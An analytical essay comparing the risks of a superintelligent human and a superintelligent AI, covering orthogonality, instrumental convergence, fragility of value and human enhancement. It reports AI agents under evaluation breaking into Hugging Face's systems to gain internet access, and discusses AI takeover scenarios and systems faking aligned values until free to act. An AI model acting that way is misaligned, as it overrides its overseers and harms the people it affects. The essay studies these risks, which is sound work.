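# Would a superintelligent human be safer than a superintelligent AI, and could enhancing humans close the gap?

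## What the symmetry claim compares

A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or biological, that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task. Writers on the subject nearly always mean a machine, but the definition could include people. A person with a sufficiently enhanced brain would qualify, and perhaps so would a detailed software copy of that brain running at high speed. If a mind far smarter than anyone alive is frightening, does it matter whether it is a person or a machine?

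*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, points out that humans owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. A mind far more intelligent than humans might take that position from them, and this seems true whether the mind is biological or artificial.

Some people hold the symmetry claim, which is that a superintelligent AI would be no more and no less benign than a superintelligent human. Someone who accepts it could expect both to cause ruin or both to be fine. People who reject it disagree about which would be more dangerous.

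### Motive and capability

The symmetry claim conflates two questions. One is about motive, or what each mind would want and how it would treat others. The other is about capability, including how fast each mind could think, how much it could remember, and whether it could copy itself. A difference between AI and humans on the first question is an asymmetry of motive, and a difference on the second is an asymmetry of capability. A person can accept or deny symmetry on each question independently, so there are four possible positions.

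| | AI and human could do about the same | The AI could do much more |
|---|---|---|
| They want the same sorts of things | Full symmetry: it makes no difference which of them arrives | An AI with a human character is still the greater power, for good or ill |
| They want different things | The two are evenly matched, so everything hangs on whose aims are better | Both differences count, and they may pull in opposite directions |

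The top right cell is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI picked up from human writing the character of a decent and rather ambitious civil servant. Its motives would be human, but it might still be more dangerous than the civil servant, because one error of judgement could spread through thousands of its copies before anybody noticed.

Capability and character are also not fully separable, because what a mind can do affects what it has reason to want. A dictator needs soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, so he has a selfish reason to keep many people alive and fed. A mind with the same final aims that could do all of that work itself would not have that reason. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its own ends will trade for what it needs when seizing it would be too risky or difficult, but will otherwise be tempted to seize it. Two minds with the same aims may therefore behave differently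 because one is more capable, and an observer could mistake this for a difference in character.

### Alignment, orthogonality and convergence

Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. A lawyer who drags out a case to run up her fees is misaligned with her client, much as a support chatbot that cuts conversations short instead of solving problems is misaligned with the company that runs it. Makers and humanity may want different things, so a general's perfectly obedient AI would be aligned with the general and possibly with nobody else. The part of the definition about makers barely applies to a superintelligent human, since people have parents and teachers but no makers who chose their goals.

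The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant chemist could devote her life to vaccines or to nerve gas, and an equally skilled program could pursue either of those goals or try to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are, so someone who thinks that human minds occupy a small, fairly friendly part of the space of possible minds can accept it.

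Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A politician who wants to abolish a tax and a rival who wants to double it must both win office first. Similarly, a machine set to prove a theorem and one set to make paperclips would both do better if they had more computers and nobody switched them off. Agents can seek power for this reason without wanting it for its own sake.

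In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra co-wrote an investigation of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk. She later said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, and that they often treated it as a general capability that might help them as a group, without a narrow plan for using it.

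Keeping one's present goals is also a convergent means, and the standard example is Gandhi. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) asked why Gandhi did not become evil, though he was free to. He answered that Gandhi cared about people and could see that an evil Gandhi would hurt them, so he had no reason to change. A mind that could edit itself would have the same motive to keep its goals. Ordinary people are less strict and often let their values shift as they age or take office, without much alarm.

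Both theses apply to agents in general, which gives the symmetry claim much of its appeal. Convergence is about means, and a human and an AI might well pursue similar ones. But orthogonality allows their final goals to differ to any degree. An argument that both would want power therefore does not establish that they would want it for the same things.

### What "benign" can mean

"Benign" is the hardest word in the claim to define. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty with his term "Friendliness", which he defined by the actions, behaviours and outcomes that a human would regard as benevolent. He added that the term implied no particular inner workings, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. His definition is a sensible way to set a target for engineers, but it is too coarse for comparing two kinds of mind because it groups together things that can occur separately.

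A mind has kind intentions if it cares about others for their own sake, but such intentions guarantee little about outcomes. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but one is wrong about the facts, and if it wins, people die despite its good will. Harm can also happen without ill will. In an old example, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, and it kills people by turning the whole solar system into computing machinery to do it.

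Restraint is also separate from kindness. A hermit with no interest in his neighbours leaves them in peace without being kind to them, and a loving relative may still interfere. Even a very powerful entity could show restraint. Yudkowsky complained that critics of powerful AI equate having absolute physical power with exercising absolute social power, as a human dictator does. An entity could in principle have such physical power and never use it, in which case everyone else would hardly know that it existed.

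"Benign" can also mean that things go well for everyone other than the superintelligence. This is the most natural reading of the claim and the most demanding, and it is the sense that matters to the people who would have to live alongside such a mind. The symmetry claim is only about motive if "benign" means kind intentions, but it also covers capability if "benign" means good results. Someone could therefore grant that an AI and a human would mean equally well and still expect very different outcomes.

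### Which human, and which AI

No superintelligent human exists to examine, so people argue from stand-ins, and three different comparisons get mixed up as a result.

The easiest comparison is between an average human and an average present-day AI system. Researchers can give both the same tests and see which one lies, shares or helps more often. These results are useful, but they come from minds with modest power that somebody else can usually correct. They don't settle how either would behave if nobody could correct it.

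The symmetry claim comes closest to comparing an enhanced human with an AI. That comparison depends heavily on how the person was enhanced. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than extra speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of doggy living would produce any human insight. A person who had merely been sped up would still be recognisably that person. Strong superhumanity would also require rewiring the mind, and the more rewiring it took, the less anyone could infer about the result from calling it human. This is the problem of value drift, in which a mind's values may change as its owner or anyone else alters it.

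The comparison also depends heavily on the kind of AI. People who say the AI would be safer than an enhanced human often have in mind one that a careful team has succeeded in aligning, while their opponents often have in mind whatever a company in a hurry releases.

The remaining comparison is between a human who seizes power and an AI that seizes power. Most people never try to take over a country, and those who do are unusual, so the kindness of the average person is weak evidence about them. An AI that seized control against its makers' wishes would likewise be one whose alignment had failed, however pleasant other AI systems were. A dictator with an army of obedient AI systems would be a mixed case, combining human motives with machine capability, which puts him in the top right cell of the table.

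The comparisons can point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 enhanced humans would seize power if they could, against 1 in 100 AIs, and that rule by such an AI would be ten times as bad as rule by such a human. If a human takeover counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for each human and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for each AI. The AI is one-fifth as likely to seize power, but its expected harm is twice as high. Someone who reports that AI systems behave better than people and someone who replies that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one may therefore both be right, because the first is talking about the probability of a takeover and the second about its severity.

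### Amplifying humans or building machines

The modern discussion began with machines alone. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

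Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the approach based on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans. His suggestions included mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and interfaces that people could use away from a desk. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

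Eight years later Yudkowsky addressed safety directly, asking whether it would be better for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human, meaning a person whose mind runs as software, or a community of them. He wrote that even if people had a working uploading device, they should prefer a Friendly AI to go first, largely because evolution has given humans a tendency to abuse power that an AI need not share. He was comparing uploads with an AI that its designers had got right, ideally one "blatantly more trustworthy" than any human. If the AI fell short of this ideal, the extra risk of using it instead of an upload should be small compared with the risk of disaster from other sources, such as biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI. He also thought that uploads and AI shared part of the danger, because humanity would face the unknown whichever became the first mind beyond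 the human level.

Yudkowsky (2008) put more weight on capability in a chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that people learn, practise and build on their discoveries, but have never rewritten their own brains, which are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI might be able to rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries, and so might gain intelligence extremely fast. That is a reason to treat a superintelligent human and a superintelligent AI differently, even for someone who thinks their motives would match.

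In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared enhancing humans with building AI as routes to superintelligence. He doubted that drugs or gene therapy in adults could raise intelligence very much, and thought that designing a brain-computer interface good enough to produce a superintelligence would be about as hard as building a full AI. He considered selecting embryos over several generations more promising, though slow. Writers on superintelligence focused mostly on machines because biology limits the size and speed of brains in ways that do not apply to computers.

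Between 2023 and 2026 the enhancement proposal returned with a different purpose. Vinge had treated amplified humans as another way to reach superintelligence. The newer advocates, Yudkowsky among them, want to stop or slow the building of superintelligent AI and use the time to make some humans smart enough to solve alignment. This fits with the calls for a ban on superintelligence that hundreds of public figures signed in October 2025, because a ban would give time for enhancement. The proposal also requires much less than a superintelligent human. Researchers clearly better than the best of today might be enough, and the warning that an enhanced human would be as dangerous as an AI is much weaker when applied to them than to a superintelligent human.

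## The argument that a superintelligent human would be as dangerous as an AI

The usual case for fearing a superintelligent AI makes surprisingly little use of the fact that it is a machine. Replace "AI" with "person" and most of the reasoning still makes sense. The argument for symmetry builds on this and has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals in humans any more than it does in machines.
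2. Power is useful for almost any goal, so humans have reason to seek it too.
3. Human values differ, and small differences grow when one mind can reshape the world.
4. People behave well partly because others can stop them, and nobody could stop a superintelligent human.

If all four premises are true of humans, a superintelligent human would be dangerous for the same reasons as a superintelligent AI. The two would not necessarily be equally dangerous, because each premise could apply more strongly to one than to the other. Someone could accept all four and still think the AI ten times more dangerous.

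### Does intelligence improve goals?

Greater intelligence tends to correct a mind's mistakes about facts, but Yudkowsky argues that it need not correct bad goals. He says "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs, a line the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). If an engineer is wrong about the strength of steel, her bridge will fall down. Nothing comparable happens to a person who wants terrible things and pursues them competently. As a mind gets smarter, its beliefs get closer to the truth, but many different sets of goals would still be possible, each perfectly consistent.

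This explanation also applies to people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of connected parts with no clearly separate goal. The goals such a mind ended up with would depend on the details of how it resolved its own conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like a human. A woman who loves her family, believes in fairness and wants to be admired has to decide what to do when these conflict, and she might decide differently if she faced the hard cases in a different order.

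One reply is that people's goals would converge if they reflected for long enough. People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and learn from one another in similar ways, while humans and AI systems share none of these similarities. Carlsmith grants this but calls robust convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it were true only of humans, intelligence would improve human goals in a way that it did not improve machine goals, and the premise would fail.

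The weaker form of the premise, that intelligence does not automatically make people good, is hard to deny. But this is only the orthogonality thesis applied to people, and it leaves open whether humans start out with better goals than AIs.

### What power costs

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) tests the second premise on her own goals. She would like some good romance, for example, and ruling the universe would probably help, but taking over would require so many resources and be so difficult that she finds the idea laughable. She thinks the same is true of almost every human goal. People who expect AI to be different assume that it could take over much more easily, and Grace asks whether it would be easy enough to make taking over the obvious plan.

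Her objection targets the standard case for AI risk, but it is also a problem for anyone who trusts humans. It suggests that ordinary people refrain from taking over the world because it is too hard, and superintelligence would make it easier for a human too.

The more someone values her present life, the better her odds must be before an attempt to seize total power is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total power is worth 100 to her, a failed attempt leaves her with 0, and her present life is worth V. If her chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p on average, so it is worth making only when p is greater than V/100. A woman whose comfortable life is worth 90 to her would need better than a 90% chance. A collector who wants as much of something as possible, and has 1% of what the world could supply, would need only a little over 1%. Extra intelligence would raise the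 odds for both of them, but only the collector would try at odds between 1% and 90%.

So power is useful to nearly everyone, but worth a serious risk only to some. How much it is worth also depends on how far ahead the person looks. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in getting better at chess. Humans plan years ahead, but rarely a hundred years.

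How dangerous an agent is also depends on how consistently it pursues its goals. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single measure of success, has an interest in controlling anything that might help. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they are probably still rivals if both projects might fail for lack of energy. No real creature is a perfect maximiser, and humans routinely ignore opportunities that would serve their stated goals. Grace thinks useful AI systems could be like this too, since a system that pursued its objective by every available means would be hard to use without great damage. A superintelligent human might be more dangerous in this respect than people are now, because if she used her new intelligence to remove her inconsistencies, she could lose some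 of the laziness and muddle that had protected other people.

### Are other people's values fragile too?

The third premise is based on what Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value. He thinks human values have several parts, and that losing one could make the future worthless. If boredom were left out, for example, the best possible future by the remaining values might be a single perfect experience repeated forever. If consciousness were left out, it might be a flourishing civilization in which nobody feels anything.

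The more general argument is called "extremal Goodhart". Suppose that, in ordinary homes, the number of books is a fair guide to how well read the family is. Someone who sets out to maximise the number of books will fill the house to the ceiling with the cheapest printed paper he can find, which won't make the family the best read in history. A hard enough search for the highest number reaches homes so unlike ordinary ones that the connection between books and reading fails. The worry is that a powerful AI whose values were only roughly like ours would similarly reshape the universe into something that ranks highly by its values but not by ours.

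Carlsmith asks how many humans would count as dangerous under this argument. As he states it, the argument sets no obvious lower limit on the difference in values that could lead to disaster. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky gives both futures as examples of lost value. If they still thought so after careful reflection, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, meaning agents who would fill the universe with something he considered worthless.

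Agreement on everyday moral questions is little reassurance, because people who agree on them may want very different things if they have unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering. They have much the same view of hospitals and torture, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would prefer it empty. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share tracks through the middle of a city but end up on opposite sides of the map. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly what the best pleasure is, and each faction would then see the others' perfect universe as a waste.

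Selfishness is a simpler source of conflict. If Bob wants pleasure and status for himself, and Sally wants them for herself, they have the same kind of values but want different worlds.

Carlsmith takes this argument to an absurd conclusion. If any small difference in values is fatal, a person can't trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves a year from now, since they might read a book or fall in love in the meantime. He doesn't hold this view, and he thinks plenty of humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who argues that AI is dangerous because value is fragile has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to other humans.

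### Dividing 100 units

Part of the explanation may be how much a mind values more of a good it already has. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between two goods, x and y, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If its values are linear, it maximises 0.9x + 0.1y. Moving one unit from y to x always gains 0.9 and loses 0.1, so the agent puts all 100 units into x.

If the agent's values are logarithmic, it maximises 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y. Extra x now adds value at the rate 0.9/x and extra y at the rate 0.1/y, so each good adds less value the more of it there already is. The agent stops shifting resources when the two rates are equal. With x + y = 100, that happens at x = 90 and y = 10.

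Suppose Ana has the logarithmic values and has to live under somebody else's division. Her weights add up to 1, so multiplying all her resources by k changes her total by ln k. We can therefore express any fall in her total as the share of her resources whose loss would lower it by the same amount.

| The ruler's values | Division | Equivalent loss to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 90 and 10 | None |
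| Logarithmic, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 80 and 20 | About 4% |
| Linear, weights 0.9 and 0.1, but obliged to leave one unit of y | 99 and 1 | About 13% |
| Linear, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 and 0 | Everything |

The ruler with the wrong weights does Ana very little harm, while a ruler with exactly her weights can ruin her. The danger therefore depends on the shape of the values as well as on the weights. (The total loss in the last row is an extreme feature of logarithms, which fall without limit as y approaches zero. If Ana could manage without any y, she would lose less.)

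This may favour humans. Most people get less and less out of extra money or food, so their wants for themselves look more like the logarithmic case. But some people want as much happiness in the universe, or as much glory for their nation, as possible, and those values may be close to linear. Carlsmith also asks why engineers couldn't give an AI values that level off, if such values make humans safe.

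The outcome also depends on what the two goods are. If y is other people getting to live as they choose, even a modest weight on y can protect them, provided the ruler's values have the right shape. In a later essay, Carlsmith stresses that human values include tolerance and helpfulness towards people with different values. An agent that gives some weight to tolerance and helpfulness is much easier to live under than one that merely likes similar things to us.

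### How close is close enough?

Grace doubts that human value is fragile in the way that matters, because Yudkowsky's examples all set one component to zero, which is a much bigger change than getting it slightly wrong. She compares human value to a face. A face without a nose looks terrible, and a child drawing from memory might leave the nose out, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. In the table, leaving out the nose corresponds to the last row, and getting the weights slightly wrong corresponds to the second.

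She also argues that "human values" covers a range of values. People would probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, she says, its control of the future should be no worse in expectation than control by humans other than you. Perhaps a slightly misaligned AI would even share the values of some version of you after reflection.

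Grace thinks training might get an AI that close. People learn their values partly from examples, much as AI systems do, so the errors may be of similar size, and engineers can reduce the AI's errors with more data. But she says training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and fakes the desired values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could then be almost anything.

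If Grace is right, the symmetry claim holds for AI systems successfully trained on human values, because they would be about as benign as people are. But this would not be very reassuring, since many people would also object to a human stranger being all-powerful.

### People nobody could stop

People have always lived together without having identical values. Carlsmith thinks this is partly because of shared norms, but that much of the rest of the explanation is checks and balances. With these in place, we don't have to find out whether we would like what our neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators. For the same reason, he suspects that the "alignment problem" is partly a problem about the balance of power.

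Grace similarly argues that even particularly evil humans usually don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Society can tolerate a wider range of values than it would choose, as long as it can reward and punish people. She expects that range to be narrower for more capable creatures, which have less to fear from punishment, and superintelligent humans would surely be among them.

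It is less clear that nobody could stop such a human. John Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) distinguishes a mind from the systems through which it acts, such as armies, laboratories and speech. Stalin was not superintelligent, but his control of the Soviet security apparatus let him kill about a million people in peacetime, in 1937 and 1938. Someone with the same brain in Switzerland could not have done it. A superintelligent person locked alone in a room would be no threat unless she could talk to someone.

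Intelligence also contributes less to human power than people tend to think. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. His advantage comes from other people's discoveries and the institutions around him. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant scientist.

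Still, von Neumann is a poor stand-in for a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, including persuasion. Alice's example suggests only that such a mind would need time and other people's help before it was beyond control. A newly enhanced human would have one body and would have to recruit supporters, so others might have more time to object than they would with an AI that could copy itself.

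In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) defend AI systems trained to imitate people. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. They argue that a system that took total control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any human, and that an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

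The first half of this is much weaker evidence about a superintelligent human than it seems. Nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so we can't learn from history how many people would have used them. Some conquerors took as much as they could reach and stopped only when they were beaten, fell ill or ran out of supplies. Laboratory experiments on power and cooperation can't show how many people would use such means either.

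The second half is more convincing. Extinction would kill the ruler's own family and friends, and most people who want power want others to obey or admire them. A human would need very strange values to prefer an empty planet. An AI with no use for people would lack these motives for keeping them alive, which supports the view that a human takeover would be less severe. But these motives offer much less protection against slavery or permanent dictatorship, which leave plenty of people alive.

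### The trouble with corporations

If an argument for disaster also applies to something familiar that has not caused one, the argument probably leaves something out. Grace tests the standard case for AI risk this way, by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that do not match human values. A company that cared only about revenue might serve people for a while, then gather enough influence to harm them openly. Corporations also have abilities far beyond any individual's, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future from humanity, but most people regard them as a serious nuisance at worst.

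An obvious response is that corporations, unlike AI, are made of humans who can rein them in, and may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace answers that if the danger depends on an AI having no humans inside it, or on its being much more coherent than a company, those conditions should be premises of the argument about AI.

A superintelligent human does badly on these conditions. A corporation's employees can refuse orders, leak documents or go home, but a single person has no internal staff who could resist her. She might also be far more intelligent and coherent than any board of directors. So whatever makes corporations tolerable does not obviously make her tolerable, even though she is human. The corporate example weakens the general case for AI doom, but it does little to show that she would be safe.

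### We never chose our descendants' values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really a fear of the future, and says our default future "was never going to be aligned". In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all this is right, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours even if nobody ever builds an advanced AI, and they may be more powerful than us while we are still alive.

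In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AI systems are our descendants too. He says that humans have passed on most of what guides their behaviour through culture for at least ten thousand years, and that people are now giving AI systems a taste for things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He thinks it would be a mistake to forbid space travel because people in space would eventually outnumber and perhaps kill the people on Earth, since the people in space would also be our descendants.

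Hanson returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He paraphrases the book as arguing that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want later, and that a powerful mind with unpredictable wants will probably kill us. He replies that this argument applies to any descendants who change through selection or training, including biological ones, and so proves far too much.

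People usually answer that AI would change faster, or that humans are less pliable. Hanson finds neither answer very persuasive. He says culture can also change people quickly, and he isn't sure why clock time should matter more than how much the creatures involved experience. He also thinks culture makes humans quite pliable. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Frank Lantz, paraphrases an exchange between Hanson and Grace as a dialogue. In Lantz's version, Grace answers that only instrumental values change much, while core values such as experiencing happiness stay fairly stable. Hanson replies that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us.

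Writers differ on how well anyone can predict a changed mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would have been very hard to foresee, from natural selection, that humans would like ice cream. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, disagreed, arguing that evolution gave animals crude detectors for useful things and that new products resembling those things were bound to trigger those detectors. Erich Grunewald replied that this may explain ice cream but hardly explains poetry, chess or monasteries. If he is right, enhanced humans would also be hard to predict, especially if the enhancement changed what they enjoyed.

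Hanson is right that people apply a double standard. Parents cannot determine their great-grandchildren's values, and almost nobody thinks this is a reason to stop having children. His appeal to evolution is weaker. Natural selection may favour creatures that support their descendants, however strange, but what selection favours does not determine what people ought to want. Past generations also handed over power gradually, to millions of children rather than a single heir, while the parents were still around to argue with them and, for a time, vote against them.

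Hanson lists three differences between ordinary cultural change and a sudden AI takeover. The AI is made of metal and mathematics, the change happens much faster (implausibly so, he thinks), and a single AI is less likely than a whole world of descendants to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first difference matters much. The first difference would not apply to a superintelligent human who seized power next year, but the other two would. If speed and concentration of power are what make a takeover frightening, then a takeover by this person would not be acceptable just because she is human.

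### If the argument succeeds

Someone who accepts the symmetry argument could conclude that AI is less special than people fear. We already share the world with billions of people whose values differ from ours, and we mostly benefit from it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that population growth reduces everyone's share of power, yet he doubted he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. He thought a world with many human-level AI agents might be fine for the same reason, but that it could go very badly if the AI systems were warlike, stayed outside human culture or naturally formed a coalition against people.

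Sotos reaches a similar conclusion with a calculation. Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization. The median time until one of them does so would be about 231 years. If a superintelligence is equivalent to one more such person, the median falls by 28 days. Sotos concludes that people should worry first about dangerous tools, especially in biotechnology, and much less about who or what might use them.

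The result depends almost entirely on treating the superintelligence as one more biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, which he equates to adding 50,000 biologists. By the same formula, the median time until civilization ends drops from 231 years to about 13. He replies that tens of thousands of dangerous humans are a nearer and likelier problem than murderous software. Whether or not he is right, 13 years is a short time, and it would be just as short if a superintelligent human posed the same 5% risk.

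The other conclusion is that superintelligent humans are unacceptable too. Carlsmith comes close to this when he says that any agent becoming dictator and optimising the universe as hard as it can is frightening, whether or not it is a machine. On this view, replacing the AI with a kind and brilliant person does not solve the problem, because nobody should hold that much power unless others can correct them. Spreading the power around would help, but Carlsmith warns that it isn't enough. If all the powerful agents are indifferent to ordinary people, it matters little how many there are, so someone who does care has to be strong enough to protect the rest.

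These points are a weak objection to the modestly enhanced researchers that newer advocates of enhancement have in mind, because those researchers would still depend on other people for collaboration, funding and housing.

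## The argument that humans start with shared values

A superintelligent human could be dangerous and still be much safer than a superintelligent AI. She would have the same kind of brain as everyone else, including the emotions and social instincts that lead most people to care about others. She would only have to keep the values she already had. An AI inherits none of this, so any good motives it has must come from its makers.

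This reasoning favours the human only if similar brains produce similar values and those values survive the change to superintelligence. It also assumes that AI systems are very unlike us, which is less obvious now that they learn from human writing.

### Why human minds are alike

In an early draft of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) gave an evolutionary explanation for why people are so similar. Suppose an instinct needs ten genes to work, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. The chance that an individual has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A gene that helps only when the other nine are present would then bring almost no advantage, so natural selection would not favour it. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species already has the other parts. Members of a species can still differ in small ways, as robins do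 in the smoothness of their feathers, but they share complex features such as wings.

The same should be true of minds. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Evolutionary psychologists call this the psychic unity of humankind. It is easy to overlook because universal behaviors, such as eating and telling stories, don't seem noteworthy to anthropologists.

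We can predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place because their brains resemble ours. Yudkowsky thinks this habit misleads us about other kinds of mind. He cites old science fiction magazines that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, presumably because the artist never considered whether a giant insect would find women attractive. He also describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil in which people who said that God could be everywhere at once retold stories as though God were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Other participants made similar mistakes, though to a lesser extent, about a fictional supercomputer called Uncomp.

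Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a huge map with all humans in a tiny circle in one corner and all biological life in a slightly larger circle around it. The rest of the map is every other mind that could exist. He says two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a human is to a petunia.

The map shows which minds are possible, but not which ones people will build. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota's atoms would make a working car, yet factories make working cars every day because the cars' designers aim for that fraction. Yudkowsky, who uses the car to make a similar point, warns against predicting what "AIs" in general will want and says the task is to choose one particular mind that we have reason to expect will have good effects. The map therefore supports only the claim that an AI won't resemble us unless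 something makes it do so, whereas another human resembles us by default.

Yudkowsky's 2001 book on Friendly AI had already made the related point that people judge whether behaviour is friendly using a lot of mental machinery they could not easily write down. Everyone who hears the story of the AI and the Riemann hypothesis knows at once that the AI's behaviour would be unfriendly, and Yudkowsky noticed that even the sceptic telling the story relies on this. When he summed up friendliness as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", he meant the summary for other humans, who could fill in the rest.

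A superintelligent AI could presumably learn to fill in the rest too, but that would not be enough. A con man understands that his victims want to keep their savings. Any advantage humans have here must be that they usually care about such things as well as understand them. But not everything humans share is good, and Yudkowsky counted a tendency to abuse power among the things they share.

### Minds built from human minds

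In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished two ways of getting an intelligence greater than ours. "Human-based AI" is made by enhancing a person or copying a person's brain into software, while "non-human-based AI" is designed or trained from scratch. He expected human-based systems to keep the basic values of the people they came from, although less basic values might shift. For example, software copies might keep the original people's desire to survive, and so value software copies more highly than biological people do.

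Human values are flawed, and human-based systems would probably inherit the flaws, but Chalmers thought it was an advantage that we understand these flaws well. He concluded that the human-based route might be less risky, and advised taking it first if possible. He also thought that the non-human-based route might well succeed sooner, and that deterring all research on it was probably unrealistic.

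He worried about non-human minds even if they were not hostile. If a very powerful system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he did not expect humans to survive in the long run. A human scientist may also be obsessed with progress, but she is likely to have friends and perhaps children, and to want them to live. These attachments limit what she will do for science, even if she never thinks of them as part of her goals.

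People who use this argument often skip Chalmers's distinction between human self-interest and moral value. He thought there was much to be said for human-based systems on grounds of self-interest, but he was less sure about their moral value. If people could create an objectively better species instead, he thought the moral case might go either way. Someone could therefore agree that a superintelligent human would be safer for us without agreeing that the universe would be better with her in charge.

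The value of a human head start also depends on whether David Hume or Immanuel Kant was right about rationality and morality. Hume held that a perfectly rational mind could have any values, which is close to the orthogonality thesis, while Kant held that a fully rational mind would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligence brings more rationality, a superintelligent machine might become moral whatever values it started with, and the human's head start would hardly matter. The more likely Hume is to be right, the more the head start matters. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

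### What "pre-aligned" means

Yudkowsky and Soares make a newer version of the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems don't, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as other people. They expect a modestly smarter human to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions, and so to remain comprehensible. They think AI differs enormously from people in both thinking and motivation, even when a company has trained it to sound human.

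"Pre-aligned" makes most sense if it means that people start close enough to decent values for ordinary upbringing and institutions to align them in most cases. This is weaker than "aligned", since no baby is born wanting what humanity wants. A baby is born with a capacity for sympathy, but she still has to learn whom to sympathise with, and she may learn this badly.

In 2001, Yudkowsky was comparing uploaded humans with a well-designed Friendly AI. He and Soares now compare humans with AI systems that companies "grow", meaning that training adjusts a system until it performs well, without anyone knowing what goals it ends up with. Although Yudkowsky may seem to have changed sides, a person could consistently rank a well-designed AI first, an enhanced human second and an AI grown by today's methods last.

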